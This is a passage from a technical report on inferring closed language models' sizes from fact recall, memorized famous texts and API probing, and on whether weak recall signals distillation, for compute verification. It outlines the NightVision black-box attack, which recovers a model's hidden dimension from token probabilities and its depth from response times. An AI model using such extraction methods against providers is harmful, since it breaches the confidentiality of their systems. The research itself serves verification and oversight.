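The floor raises small models' scores most. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, almost never declines to answer. In Li's later data it got 6% of the grade-six questions right and 93% wrong, so its score for that grade is −87% with the penalty alone and zero with the floor. Over all seven grades, the floor raises its score from about −7% to 32%. GPT-5.5 has a negative score only in grade seven, so the floor raises its overall score only from 66% to 74%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 73 points to 42. This makes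 the calibration line flatter, so a high score corresponds to a much larger size. In the later data, with the same penalty, GPT-5.5's estimated size is 4.9 trillion parameters with the floor and 1.5 trillion without it.

The critics also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong, nearly all of them in the harder grades. Most were about researchers who shared a name with someone else, which left it unclear who was meant. For one question, about the highest peak in Bangladesh, newer surveys had overturned the expected answer.

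After the critics removed the floor and the flawed questions, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% band from roughly 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They argued that a method can't support a precise figure if its answer falls sixfold after two corrections, and they did not offer the new estimate as the true size. The new line also fitted the open models less well, with an R² of 0.815 against 0.917 before.

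Li accepted the criticism. He explained that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and had picked the scoring settings that best fitted the open models. He then listed the size estimates for GPT-5.5 under ten combinations of penalty, floor and calibration set. They ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, though all were based on the same answers. He conceded that he should have reported a range, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

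The revised paper drops the penalty, so no score can fall below zero and the floor no longer matters. It also removes 89 questions that an automatic check found ambiguous, and it calibrates on 93 models instead of 89. It now estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range includes the original estimate of 9.7 trillion and, at its lower end, the critics' estimate of 1.5 trillion.

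Removing the ambiguous questions moved the estimates for leading models by less than 5%, so flawed questions explain little of the change. Scoring explains much of it, but not all. Li had already calculated an estimate of 7.6 trillion without a penalty in his reply to the critics. The further drop to 4.7 trillion must come from other differences between the versions, perhaps the choice of open models or the wording and marking of the questions.

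A good fit to the open models doesn't show which scoring rule is right. With the floor in place, Li tried penalties from zero to two points per wrong answer, and R² stayed between 0.91 and 0.94. But the size estimates for individual closed models changed two- to threefold, depending mostly on how readily each model refuses to answer. Li chose no penalty because that leaves no setting for anyone to adjust toward a preferred result. That is a sensible reason, but it isn't evidence that the estimated sizes are correct.

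The critics still found that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of size, and they considered estimating size from stored facts sound. They also refitted the time trend in several ways, with controls for developer and model family and with and without the floor. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, whereas the Densing Law would require about 1.2. But the critique overturned the claim to know the size of any particular closed model to better than an order of magnitude.

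### Applying the test to a suspect model

An investigator can't estimate a closed model's size from its IKP score and then use the same score to judge whether the model knows too little for that size. The estimate is the size at which a typical model would get that score, so the residual is zero by construction. To find a shortfall, the investigator needs an independent measure of size. Anyone can count an open model's parameters, but analysts sometimes estimate a closed model's size from the price and speed of the service, which Li says leaves an error of a factor of two or more.

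Another problem is that five of the six reference models, whose answers were used to grade the questions, are also among the 93 models that calibrate the line. Li left out each model in turn and the fit barely changed, with an R² of 0.907, but this check doesn't remove the reference models' influence on the questions. Grade five consists of questions that Kimi K2.5 answered correctly and the smaller reference models did not, and grade six consists of questions that Kimi K2.5 got wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got right. Kimi K2.5 scored 92% in grade five, higher than any other open model, but only 21% in grade six, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% with reasoning and the smaller GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 30%. Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5, scored 83% and 16%. Other Moonshot models trained on similar text could show the same gap between grades because K2.5 helped to select the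 questions.

The reported accuracy also leaves out the models that fit worst, because before fitting the line Li excluded open models that refused unusually often or whose recall seemed to have been damaged by post-training. In the larger set of 100 open models he used to test the Densing Law, size explains 81.5% of the variation in scores rather than 91%, which roughly doubles the unexplained share. The lower figure is probably fairer for forensic work, because an investigator doesn't know in advance whether a suspect model is typical, and an unusual training history is what the investigator is trying to detect.

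For the largest models, the line is an extrapolation. The largest open models on which Li could check it are DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's K2 series, with about a trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is three times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, about 3.5 trillion with a band from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, is also above the range Li could check.

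The score also depends on what text a developer chose. Li found that the prominence of a fact's subject was a poor guide to how well models knew the fact. For 78 entities with Wikipedia traffic data, page views correlated with recognition at 0.77, but for researchers, citations and a related measure of impact explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Models knew the founding years of journals much better than the journals' prominence would predict, and the founding years of towns much worse. Li's explanation is that models learn a fact better when more documents state that fact. Every reference to an article repeats the journal's name and a date, but a town's founding year may appear only in a paragraph on its history.

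Of the 600 questions in the three hardest grades, 43% are about computer scientists. A model pretrained on an unusually large share of computer science papers, perhaps to improve its coding, would probably score higher and look larger than it is, while one pretrained with such papers filtered out would look smaller. Neither effect would be evidence about a teacher.

A developer could also cheat, because the questions are public. Training a model on 1,400 answers would take almost no compute and would make it look much larger, while training it to decline obscure questions would make it look smaller. Li suggests drawing new questions from the same databases. This takes a few hours of computing, but checking the questions takes longer. When he audited candidate questions on various kinds of obscure fact, between a third and nearly half failed a check against the web. Wikidata was often out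 of date on company headquarters, and it sometimes credited a sculpture to the foundry that cast it. A question with a wrong official answer looks extremely hard, and five questions moved from grade seven to grade five after Li corrected their answers.

### Memorized books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tries to avoid the effect of different training data by using 37 texts that almost every developer's data must contain many times over, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The test gives a model a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens and asks for the next word. Larger models get more words right because they have memorized more of each text.

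Nikolić measured accuracy on 100 random fragments of each text at each of six lengths. To separate memory from general skill at guessing words, Nikolić subtracted each model's accuracy on four obscure recent works and kept both the original and adjusted figures, which gave 444 numbers per model. Principal component analysis then combined these into the single number that best separated the models from one another. Among 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, that number predicted size with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out one model at a time, every estimate fell within a factor of two of the true size.

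To be safe, Nikolić treats half of this estimate as a minimum size. A second minimum comes from comparing the model with each of the dense models, text by text. If it does significantly better than a dense model with 111 billion parameters, for example, Nikolić infers that it has at least 111 billion. The published bound is the higher of the two minimums.

Nikolić then tried the method on 16 sparse open models. The bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so none was too high, but some were very loose. The table compares some of them with the revised IKP estimates, using the higher IKP score where Li tested a model both with and without reasoning.

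| Model | Published size | IKP estimate | Minimum from famous texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1.3 trillion | 222 billion |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 356 billion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 1.6 trillion | 433 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 2.2 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 1.1 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | About 120 billion | 405 billion |

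A minimum of 111 billion is compatible with 2.2 trillion, so most rows show only that the bounds are loose. The two methods do conflict over Claude Sonnet 4, because the top of its IKP band, about 390 billion, is below Nikolić's minimum. The most likely reason is that this model refuses many obscure questions, which IKP counts as not knowing the answers. Anthropic may also have trained on more copies of famous books than other developers, which would make the minimum too high.

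Nikolić offers some evidence that models from different developers have had similar exposure to famous texts. Models largely agree on which of the 37 texts are easiest to continue, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs of models. The average correlation was only 0.43 on the four obscure works. Four works are too few for a stable ranking, but the result suggests that developers' training data differs more in obscure material, which IKP depends on, than in famous texts.

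Because the test gives only a minimum size, it can show that a model is larger than its developer says, but not that it is smaller. If a developer claimed that a closed model had 50 billion parameters and the test put it above 400 billion, the developer would need to explain the difference, and the declared training compute would also be in doubt. The test requires a general-purpose model with its reasoning turned off. Heavy training on code can lower the minimum by making a model forget literature, and a developer would also lower it by deliberately removing famous books, for example over copyright.

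### Output probabilities and response times

Both of these tests depend on what a model has memorized. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called NightVision that doesn't, so it might provide the independent size estimate an investigator needs.

NightVision first estimates the model's hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next. At the last step, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens and the list only 4,096 numbers, so the scores can't vary independently. In a table of scores with one row per prompt, every row is a mixture of the same 4,096 or fewer patterns, and counting the patterns gives the hidden dimension.

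Earlier attacks used the same principle, but they needed a setting that let customers raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens, and the main providers have since removed or restricted it. NightVision needs only the probability of each token the model produces. Ellis and colleagues sent strings of mixed symbols, including Arabic letters, Braille and emoji, because such prompts lead a model to spread its probability over many possible next tokens. They used up to 20,000 prompts and sampled up to a million replies to each, so that most of the prompts had thousands of tokens in common, and they built the table from those tokens and prompts.

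Probabilities don't reveal how many layers a model has, so the researchers used response times. For a very long prompt, the time before the first token of the reply grows roughly in proportion to

number of layers × hidden dimension × (prompt length)²

They measured this relation on open models of known design and solved it for the number of layers in the target model. They then calculated the parameter count by assuming a common dense architecture. For 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this calculation gives about 8 billion parameters.

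Over 32 open models, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, even given the true hidden dimension. With the estimated hidden dimension, the average error in parameter count was about 65%. That still compares well with IKP's band, but the comparison is inexact because the 65% is an average error, while the band is a range meant to contain nine models in ten.

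The attack is hard to carry out in practice. It typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. It works only if the provider returns probabilities, and its timing step works only if the investigator has calibrated it for similar chips and software. The largest model that Ellis and colleagues tested had 30 billion parameters, and they have not tried the timing step on sparse models in commercial service. The formula for parameter count assumes a dense model, so it could miss most of the parameters in a sparse model with ten times as many total as active parameters.

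## Other causes of strong reasoning with weak recall

A model can reason well but recall few facts even if its developer never distilled it from a teacher model. The developer may have kept the model small and trained it for a long time, taught it to decline questions it might get wrong, or removed parts of it after training. Released models show each of these effects, and some of the shortfalls in recall are far larger than the one or two points that He and colleagues measured after distillation in mid-training. Other models know more than their size suggests, also for various reasons.

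### A long training run for a small model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two sparse models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports their sizes, scores and, unusually, the chip time used to train them. The larger model uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters on each token, and the smaller uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion. After pretraining, OpenAI trained both with RL methods similar to those it had used for its reasoning model o3. The table shows their scores without tools, and the scores on reasoning tests are from the highest reasoning setting.

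| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (%) | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 2,463 | 2,230 |
| GPQA-Diamond (%) | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 90.0 | 85.3 |
| SimpleQA, correct answers (%) | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers (%) | 78.2 | 91.4 |

The smaller model almost matches the larger one in competition mathematics but answers well under half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. Refusals can't explain the low scores, since the models declined only about 5% and 2% of the questions. gpt-oss-120b approaches the reasoning scores of OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered 23.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

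OpenAI reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 25% of that speed, the middle of Epoch AI's range of 15% to 35% for pretraining, the conversion is

2.1 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The full range of assumed speeds gives 1.1 to 2.6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, roughly a fifth of the European threshold for systemic risk. That is a lot for a model with 5.1 billion active parameters. If all of it had gone to pretraining, the usual formula would imply about 60 trillion tokens, four times as many as Meta used for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. OpenAI says only that it used "trillions". Some of the hours may have gone to RL, or the chips may have run more slowly than assumed.

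Gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer GPU-hours to train than gpt-oss-120b, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B, a dense model, took nearly four times as much compute, about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. The two score almost the same on IKP, at 43.5% for gpt-oss-20b and 43.8% for Llama 3 8B. Gpt-oss-20b has more than twice as many parameters to store facts in, which probably made up for the smaller amount of compute.

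Gpt-oss seemed to many users to be strong at reasoning but weak on factual knowledge. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi collected early reactions and concluded that the models were good in the reasoning domains they targeted but had "very little inherent world knowledge". Someone who compared the AIME and SimpleQA scores without knowing how the models were trained might well have suspected distillation or a small pretraining run.

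OpenAI's explanation is that smaller models know less than larger ones, and the results in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (IKP) support it. In the paper's appendix, gpt-oss-120b scores 56.4%, the score of a typical model with 106 billion parameters. This is less than one percentage point below the score expected for its actual size, and gpt-oss-20b is less than two points below the score expected for its size. The ten open models in the appendix with 104 to 123 billion parameters score between 46.6% and 61.3%, and gpt-oss-120b is near the middle. Its knowledge is typical for its size, although narrow for a model that reasons so well.

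The effect of the choice of text is less clear. OpenAI says it trained the models with a focus on "STEM, coding, and general knowledge", though it did filter out harmful material, especially hazardous biology. If the focus on science and code had crowded out other facts, the models should score below others of their size. IKP might not reveal such a gap, because so many of its hard questions are about computer scientists. SimpleQA covers a wider range of topics, but OpenAI compares the models on it only with o4-mini, whose size is secret.

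Training text can affect recall even between neighboring fields. The models Li tested recognized researchers in information retrieval 57% of the time, but equally well-cited researchers in human-computer interaction only 26%. He suggests that the better-known fields have more tutorials, course notes and blog posts. The figures are rough because each group had only seven researchers, but a developer who collects more of one kind of writing could plausibly change a model's recall on one topic by tens of percentage points without changing its size or compute.

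OpenAI's account of the training mentions no teacher, but OpenAI could have used text written by its own larger models, so the gpt-oss models can't serve as examples of training without any distillation. They are still evidence that a model whose developer reports a training run of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP can answer only one in six SimpleQA questions correctly.

### Models that decline to answer

IKP gives no credit for a refusal, so a model that often says it doesn't know will look smaller than it is. Two Anthropic models show how large the effect might be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which corresponds to about 1.1 trillion parameters, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which corresponds to about 49 billion. On the fifth of the seven difficulty levels, 3.7 declined 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 declined 85%.

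Li concludes that most of the 21.5-point gap comes from refusal policy if Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as its predecessor. Nobody outside Anthropic can check that condition, because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of either model, and Sonnet 4 could be smaller or pretrained on different text. In grade five, Sonnet 4 was right on roughly 94% of the questions it attempted and Sonnet 3.7 on 91%. Sonnet 4 could have produced this pattern by knowing the same facts and being more cautious, or by knowing fewer facts and declining the rest. To tell which, a tester would have to make Sonnet 4 guess on the questions it declined and see how often it was right.

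Open models provide firmer evidence because their parameter counts are public and the model they were built from is sometimes known. Nex-N1, which Nex-AGI built on DeepSeek V3.1, has 671 billion parameters but scored 38.4%, which is typical of a model with 8 billion. DeepSeek V3.1 itself scored 58.9%. Nex-N1 declined to answer about 99% of the grade-five questions. Hermes 3, a version of Meta's Llama with 405 billion parameters, declined about 93% and scored 20 points below the expected score for its size.

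Post-training can lower a recall score by 20 points or more without any change in parameter count or pretraining, while doubling the pretraining tokens might raise it by about three points. An investigator who ignored refusals could easily mistake a cautious model for one with little pretraining.

The wrong-answer rate helps show when this is happening. Li counted how often models gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on hard questions they failed. The rate was 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, but about 11% on average for Anthropic's models. It can also change sharply from one generation to the next, and was only 3% to 4% for the smaller GPT-5 models. Comparing a suspect model only with models that decline about equally often would remove much of the bias, but would leave few models for comparison.

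Guessing can raise a score too. SmolLM2-360M, which has 362 million parameters, scored 18% on the hardest grade of questions, close to GPT-5.5's 20%. It hardly ever declines to answer, and it was wrong on the other 82%. Some questions, such as which country a mountain is in, have few plausible answers, and naming the right research field alone earns half a mark. Largely because of points from guesses like these, it scored like a typical model with about 2 billion parameters.

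### Thinking before answering

Whether a model reasons before it answers can affect its score as much as refusal policy does, partly because reasoning changes how often the model refuses. Li tested 30 models with and without reasoning. Scores rose by an average of 2.3 points with reasoning, but the change for individual models ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3.

The largest gain was in DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 60.1% without reasoning, which corresponds to 181 billion parameters, and 77.3% with reasoning, which corresponds to 2.2 trillion. The parameters are the same with and without reasoning, so the model had already stored the additional facts. It declined about 64% of the questions in grade five without reasoning and about 4% with it. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 14.6 points, and its refusals in grade five fell from about 74% to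 23%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points with reasoning, as its refusals in the same grade rose from 15% to about half.

Scores changed much less for models that seldom refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5 answered nearly every grade-five question in either mode, and their scores moved by less than a point. This suggests that most of the large changes come from how often a model is willing to answer, and a smaller part from better retrieval. The two are hard to separate, because reasoning that helps a model recall a half-remembered name may also make the model more likely to give it.

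Opus 4.1 is also better evidence that refusals can hide knowledge than the two Sonnets are. It answered 71% of the grade-five questions correctly with reasoning and 25% without. Its estimated size is about 850 billion parameters with reasoning and about 100 billion without.

### Cutting parts out of a trained model

A sparse model consists mostly of experts, which are small networks inside each layer. A router picks a few of them for each token. All the experts still take up memory, so engineers sometimes delete the less useful ones, which is called expert pruning. Pruning doesn't change the training compute, since the developer has already trained the full model, but it removes parameters that may hold facts.

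One common method, REAP, runs the model on sample text and scores each expert by

importance = average of (router's weight × size of the expert's output)

Each expert's score is an average over the sample-text tokens that the router sent to that expert. The engineer deletes the experts with the lowest scores, so what the pruned model can still do depends on the sample text.

Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested the effect of deleting experts from four sparse models. Deleting half of the experts at random reduced performance on biomedical writing tasks by 19% in Qwen3.6, which has 256 experts per layer, and by 75% in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32. When they used 128 examples of biomedical text to choose which experts to delete, Qwen3.6 kept nearly all of its performance on those tasks. But performance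 outside biomedicine, on tests that included school mathematics, coding and MMLU, fell quickly.

Pruning for code has the reverse effect. *GLM-5.2-504B*, by a developer who publishes as 0xSero, describes a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that keeps 168 of the 256 experts in each layer, which cuts the model from about 750 billion parameters to 504 billion. 0xSero used records of coding work to choose which experts to keep, then retrained only the routers, about 0.016% of the parameters, to match the full model's output probabilities. On a coding test in six programming languages, the pruned model scored between 3.4 points lower and 3.9 points higher than the original. But it fell into repetitive loops on 7.2% of 2,000 real prompts, compared with 3.6% for the original.

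In *GLM-5.2-504B-K*, 0xSero explains that using coding records to choose which experts to keep undervalues those used mainly for knowledge and reasoning, so this second pruned version restores eight knowledge experts per layer. 0xSero did not test factual recall, but a user, rene98c, compared the versions in *Knowledge degradation across the 504B REAP variants* by asking about the film *The Equalizer*. The full model named the lead actor, the director and the main characters. The first pruned version garbled the title even though it was in the question, and the second got the actor right but not the director. The comparison covered only one film and an AI model wrote up the results, so the evidence is anecdotal, though consistent with 0xSero's explanation.

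A larger test used all 14,042 questions of MMLU. *GLM 5.2 MaxMin108 GGUF*, the description of another pruned version, gives scores of 87.3% for a compressed GLM-5.2 with all its experts and 62.8% for one with half of them removed. The score fell more on science and mathematics questions (25 points) than on humanities questions (20 points). The two versions also differ in how coarsely their parameters are rounded, so pruning may not account for the whole loss.

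Pruning can also damage reasoning if it removes too many experts or if the sample text used to choose them doesn't suit the model's purpose. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) reports that removing half the experts can leave code generation almost unharmed. But a 122-billion-parameter reasoning model that kept only a quarter of its experts often repeated itself word for word until it reached its token limit. In *GLM 5.3 Flash REAP 250B A18B*, selecting experts on chat text alone removed most of a model's coding ability, because the experts that specialize in code ranked near the bottom. Moderate pruning for code should therefore weaken recall and leave coding intact, while other pruning choices produce different results.

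The most useful measurement of lost facts comes from a dense model, Nemotron Super 49B, which NVIDIA made by cutting Llama 3.3 70B down to 49 billion parameters and retraining what was left. In Li's appendix, Llama 3.3 70B scores 56.8% and the smaller model 46.1%. The difference in size should account for only about 2.5 of the 10.7 points. On grade-four questions, the original answered 71% correctly and 14% wrongly, whereas the pruned model answered 36% correctly and 47% wrongly. The two models declined to answer about equally often, so the pruned model had lost access to many of the facts. Pruning may not be the whole cause, because NVIDIA's later training for reasoning may have made the model forget some of them. The case is also awkward for anyone trying to tell distillation from other causes, because NVIDIA used the original model as a teacher in the retraining.

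### Training and tools that raise recall

A developer can also raise recall without more parameters or a much longer run. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had models generate their own ways of studying a set of documents, then trained them on the results. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on the relevant source documents answered 66% of a set of SimpleQA questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 16% after ordinary fine-tuning. On FinanceBench, a test about company finances, it answered 26%, compared with about 10%.

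For comparison, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of the full SimpleQA, although the two sets of questions differ and the small model had been trained on material from the documents its questions came from. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 16 billion bits, and the answers to 1,400 questions at 50 bits each would take up only 70,000. Small models therefore have room for almost any short list of facts, but not for all the facts that a large model stores. A test can only sample those facts, so the result doesn't mean that an 8-billion-parameter model can store as many facts as a large one.

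Lin and colleagues also found that their method works at the scale of pretraining, so a developer might adopt it simply to make a model more accurate. A recall test would then make the model look larger, or pretrained on more tokens, even if the developer didn't intend to mislead anyone. A developer who knew the test could also deliberately raise or lower the score.

Search tools have a more obvious effect. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to browse the web and notes that browsing reduces wrong answers, so it turned browsing off for SimpleQA. Someone who tests a closed model through a paid service has to trust that the provider has turned search off too. Li argues that search probably didn't affect his results, because no model scored above about 28% on the hardest grade, and a model with a search engine should easily find where a river ends. This check is sensible for whole groups of models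 but would be less reliable for a single model that searched only occasionally. With an open model, the investigator can rule out search by running it on a computer with no internet connection.

Some high scores have no agreed explanation. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored 74.8%, which corresponds to a model with about 1.5 trillion. Its score is nearly 12 points above the one expected for its size, while nine in ten models fall within 8 points. Guessing probably isn't the cause, because V4 Flash was wrong less often than many weaker models. The cause could be a very long pretraining run, text unusually rich in facts, or distillation from a larger model during pretraining, which raised recall in the OLMo-2 experiments. If it was distillation, then learning from a teacher improved this model's recall, contrary to the assumption behind the proposed inference.

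### How much models with known teachers recall

If distillation produced unusually weak recall, models whose developers describe them as distilled should score lower on factual recall than others of the same size. DeepSeek trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B on solutions written by R1. Meta has said that it distilled its Llama 4 models from a larger model called Behemoth, and Google has said that it used distillation to pretrain Gemma 3.

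Li used the distilled label only to check his time trend, and removing the two R1 models left the monthly gain almost unchanged. He did not compare distilled models with the rest, but his appendix gives the scores needed to calculate the residuals. The table lists the residuals, in points, for eight distilled models and four others.

| Model | Group | Parameters | IKP score (%) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
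| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Distilled | 70 billion | 57.2 | +3.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 32 billion | 43.5 | −4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Distilled | 402 billion | 64.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Distilled | 109 billion | 48.8 | −7.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Distilled | 27 billion | 46.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Distilled | 12 billion | 40.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Distilled | 4 billion | 33.0 | −0.8 |
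| Gemma 3 1B | Distilled | 1 billion | 20.4 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Comparison | 71 billion | 56.8 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Comparison | 73 billion | 49.7 | −4.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Comparison | 32 billion | 47.5 | −0.6 |
| Nemotron-70B | Comparison | 70 billion | 54.9 | +1.4 |

The eight distilled models average about 2 points below the line, close to the loss He and colleagues measured directly after mid-training. But the models come from only three developers, and their residuals span more than 11 points. Seven fall within the 8 points that cover most models, and Scout is at the edge.

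The two R1 models mostly resemble the families they came from. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is 3.7 points above the line, and its base, Llama 3.3 70B, is 3.2 above. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is 4.6 below, and Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model of the same generation as its base, is 4.1 below. A small residual that exists before distillation and remains afterward most likely comes from pretraining, as we would expect if written solutions contain few facts.

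Only the comparison with QwQ-32B favors the proposed inference. Alibaba built QwQ-32B from the same generation of Qwen models, mainly with RL, and it scored 4 points higher than the R1-distilled Qwen of the same size. Distillation might have removed some facts that RL preserved, but one pair of models is too little evidence to show this, and 4 points is only half the usual scatter.

The two Llama models had equal scores but behaved differently. In grade five, Llama 3.3 70B declined about 61% of the questions and the distilled version only about 28%. The distilled version got 6 percentage points more of the questions right and 27 points more wrong, so training on R1's solutions seems to have made it much more willing to guess. The original model apparently could not have answered most of the questions it declined, so its refusals, unlike those of Opus 4.1, hid little knowledge.

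Llama 4 Scout is the distilled model that best fits the expected profile, but the published figures for it conflict. In the main text, Li says the test estimates 18 billion parameters for this 109-billion-parameter model and 490 billion for Nemotron-70B. In the appendix, the estimates are 35 billion and 86 billion. The appendix figures follow from the published scores and the calibration line, so the main-text figures are probably left over from an earlier version. With the appendix figures, Nemotron-70B is not an outlier.

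Scout's low score is unlikely to come from heavy refusal training, which Li suggests as the cause. By his own counts, Scout answered 45% of the grade-four questions correctly and 44% wrongly, so it declined only about 11%. The larger Maverick answered 80% correctly and 14% wrongly. Scout evidently lacked many of these facts or couldn't retrieve them. Distillation from Behemoth could have contributed, but Meta used the same teacher for Maverick, whose score is close to normal for its size. Differences in the training text or the length of the training run are at least as likely to explain Scout's score.

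Some models also have much larger shortfalls than Scout's, with no known connection to a teacher. Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B has 80 billion parameters and scored 36.8% with reasoning, nearly 18 points below its expected score. It gave wrong answers to 83% of the grade-four questions, so refusals don't explain the shortfall. MiniMax-M1 has 456 billion parameters and scored 43.4%, about 23 points below its expected score. It also missed about a third of the easiest questions, which a model with half a billion parameters gets right 94% of the time, so the most likely explanation for MiniMax-M1's shortfall is a fault in the service or the test setup.

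## What each explanation predicts, and how far a profile can separate them

A model can do poorly on obscure facts for many reasons, so a shortfall alone is weak evidence for any one of them. An investigator has to estimate how often each possible cause would produce the profile, then compare the estimates.

### Comparing two explanations

The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if another is true. Suppose a car is wet in the morning because its owner either left it out in the rain or took it to a car wash. Both would almost certainly leave it wet, so the ratio is about 1 and the wet car doesn't help us choose between them, though it does make a night in the garage unlikely. The street is better evidence. If it is wet after 90% of rainy nights but only 1% of dry ones, a wet street has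 a ratio of 90 in favor of rain.

The ratio multiplies whatever odds one started with:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If rain was initially half as likely as the car wash, the wet street raises the odds of rain over the car wash from 1:2 to 45:1.

Some proposed tests for hidden training have ratios this high. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting the rhythm of repeated training steps in a data center's power use. In simulations where the operator didn't try to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a ratio of 96. An inspector who saw a 5% chance of a hidden run beforehand should put it at about 83% after an alarm. An operator who varied the amount of work in each step could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method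 still detected at least 87% of such runs from a day of readings. These ratios are much higher than a profile's, but the method requires a meter at the right site during the run, while testing a profile requires only the finished model.

### The predictions side by side

The table compares a suspect model with others of the same size and release date.

| Explanation | Reasoning | Recall of obscure facts |
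|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden, ordinary methods | Typical | Typical |
| Distillation after pretraining | Much stronger | Unchanged, or one to two points weaker |
| Distillation during pretraining | Stronger | Slightly stronger |
| Hidden pretraining on more text of the same mix | Somewhat stronger | Stronger |
| Hidden pretraining on code and mathematics | Stronger | Unchanged or weaker |
| Hidden RL on mathematics and code | Much stronger | Unchanged or slightly stronger |
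| Better data or methods | Stronger | Weaker, unchanged or stronger, depending on the data |

Hidden RL, hidden pretraining on code, and better methods can all produce the strong reasoning and ordinary or weak recall expected from distillation. Using a teacher during pretraining could likewise produce the strong reasoning and strong recall expected from a large undeclared run, since it raised both in experiments by He and colleagues.

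The prediction that more text of the same mix improves recall rests on how often a model sees each fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) models the chance of a correct answer as

1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

Here x is the number of times the fact appears in the training data, L₀ is the error that remains however often the fact appears, x₀ is the error that repetition can remove, and α measures how efficiently the model learns from repetition. Doubling the tokens doubles x. For facts that already appear many times, this divides the removable error by about 2^α. If α were 0.1, a model that got half its answers wrong, with all of that error removable, would gain about 3 percentage points from a doubling. The BLOOM results suggest roughly the same gain.

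### When the weights are public

When a model's weights are published, its parameter count is known, so the only useful part of its recall score is the residual, the difference between that score and the one expected for its size. On the calibration line from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (IKP), a model with 100 billion parameters should score about 56%, with a 90% band from 48% to 64%.

The band is far wider than the one or two points of recall that He and colleagues' students lost on other tests. Smaller sources of error would also hide such a loss. IKP's separate lines for dense and sparse models predict that a 100-billion-parameter model will score 54.7% if dense and 57.2% if sparse. Which 1,311 questions happened to be included in the cleaned test could move a score by about a point.

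A rough calculation shows how little such a loss can prove. Suppose the residuals follow a bell curve, so that a 90% band of 8 points means a standard deviation, σ, of about 4.9 points. If an explanation shifts the expected score by d points, then for a model with residual r, the likelihood ratio of that explanation against "nothing hidden" is

exp([r² − (r − d)²] / 2σ²)

The table uses a loss of 1.5 points for distillation. For hidden pretraining, it uses gains of 3 points for twice the tokens and 10 points for ten times the tokens, which again come from the BLOOM results.

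| Model's residual | Distillation | Twice the tokens | Ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points below the line | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.004 |
| On the line | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 8 points above the line | 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

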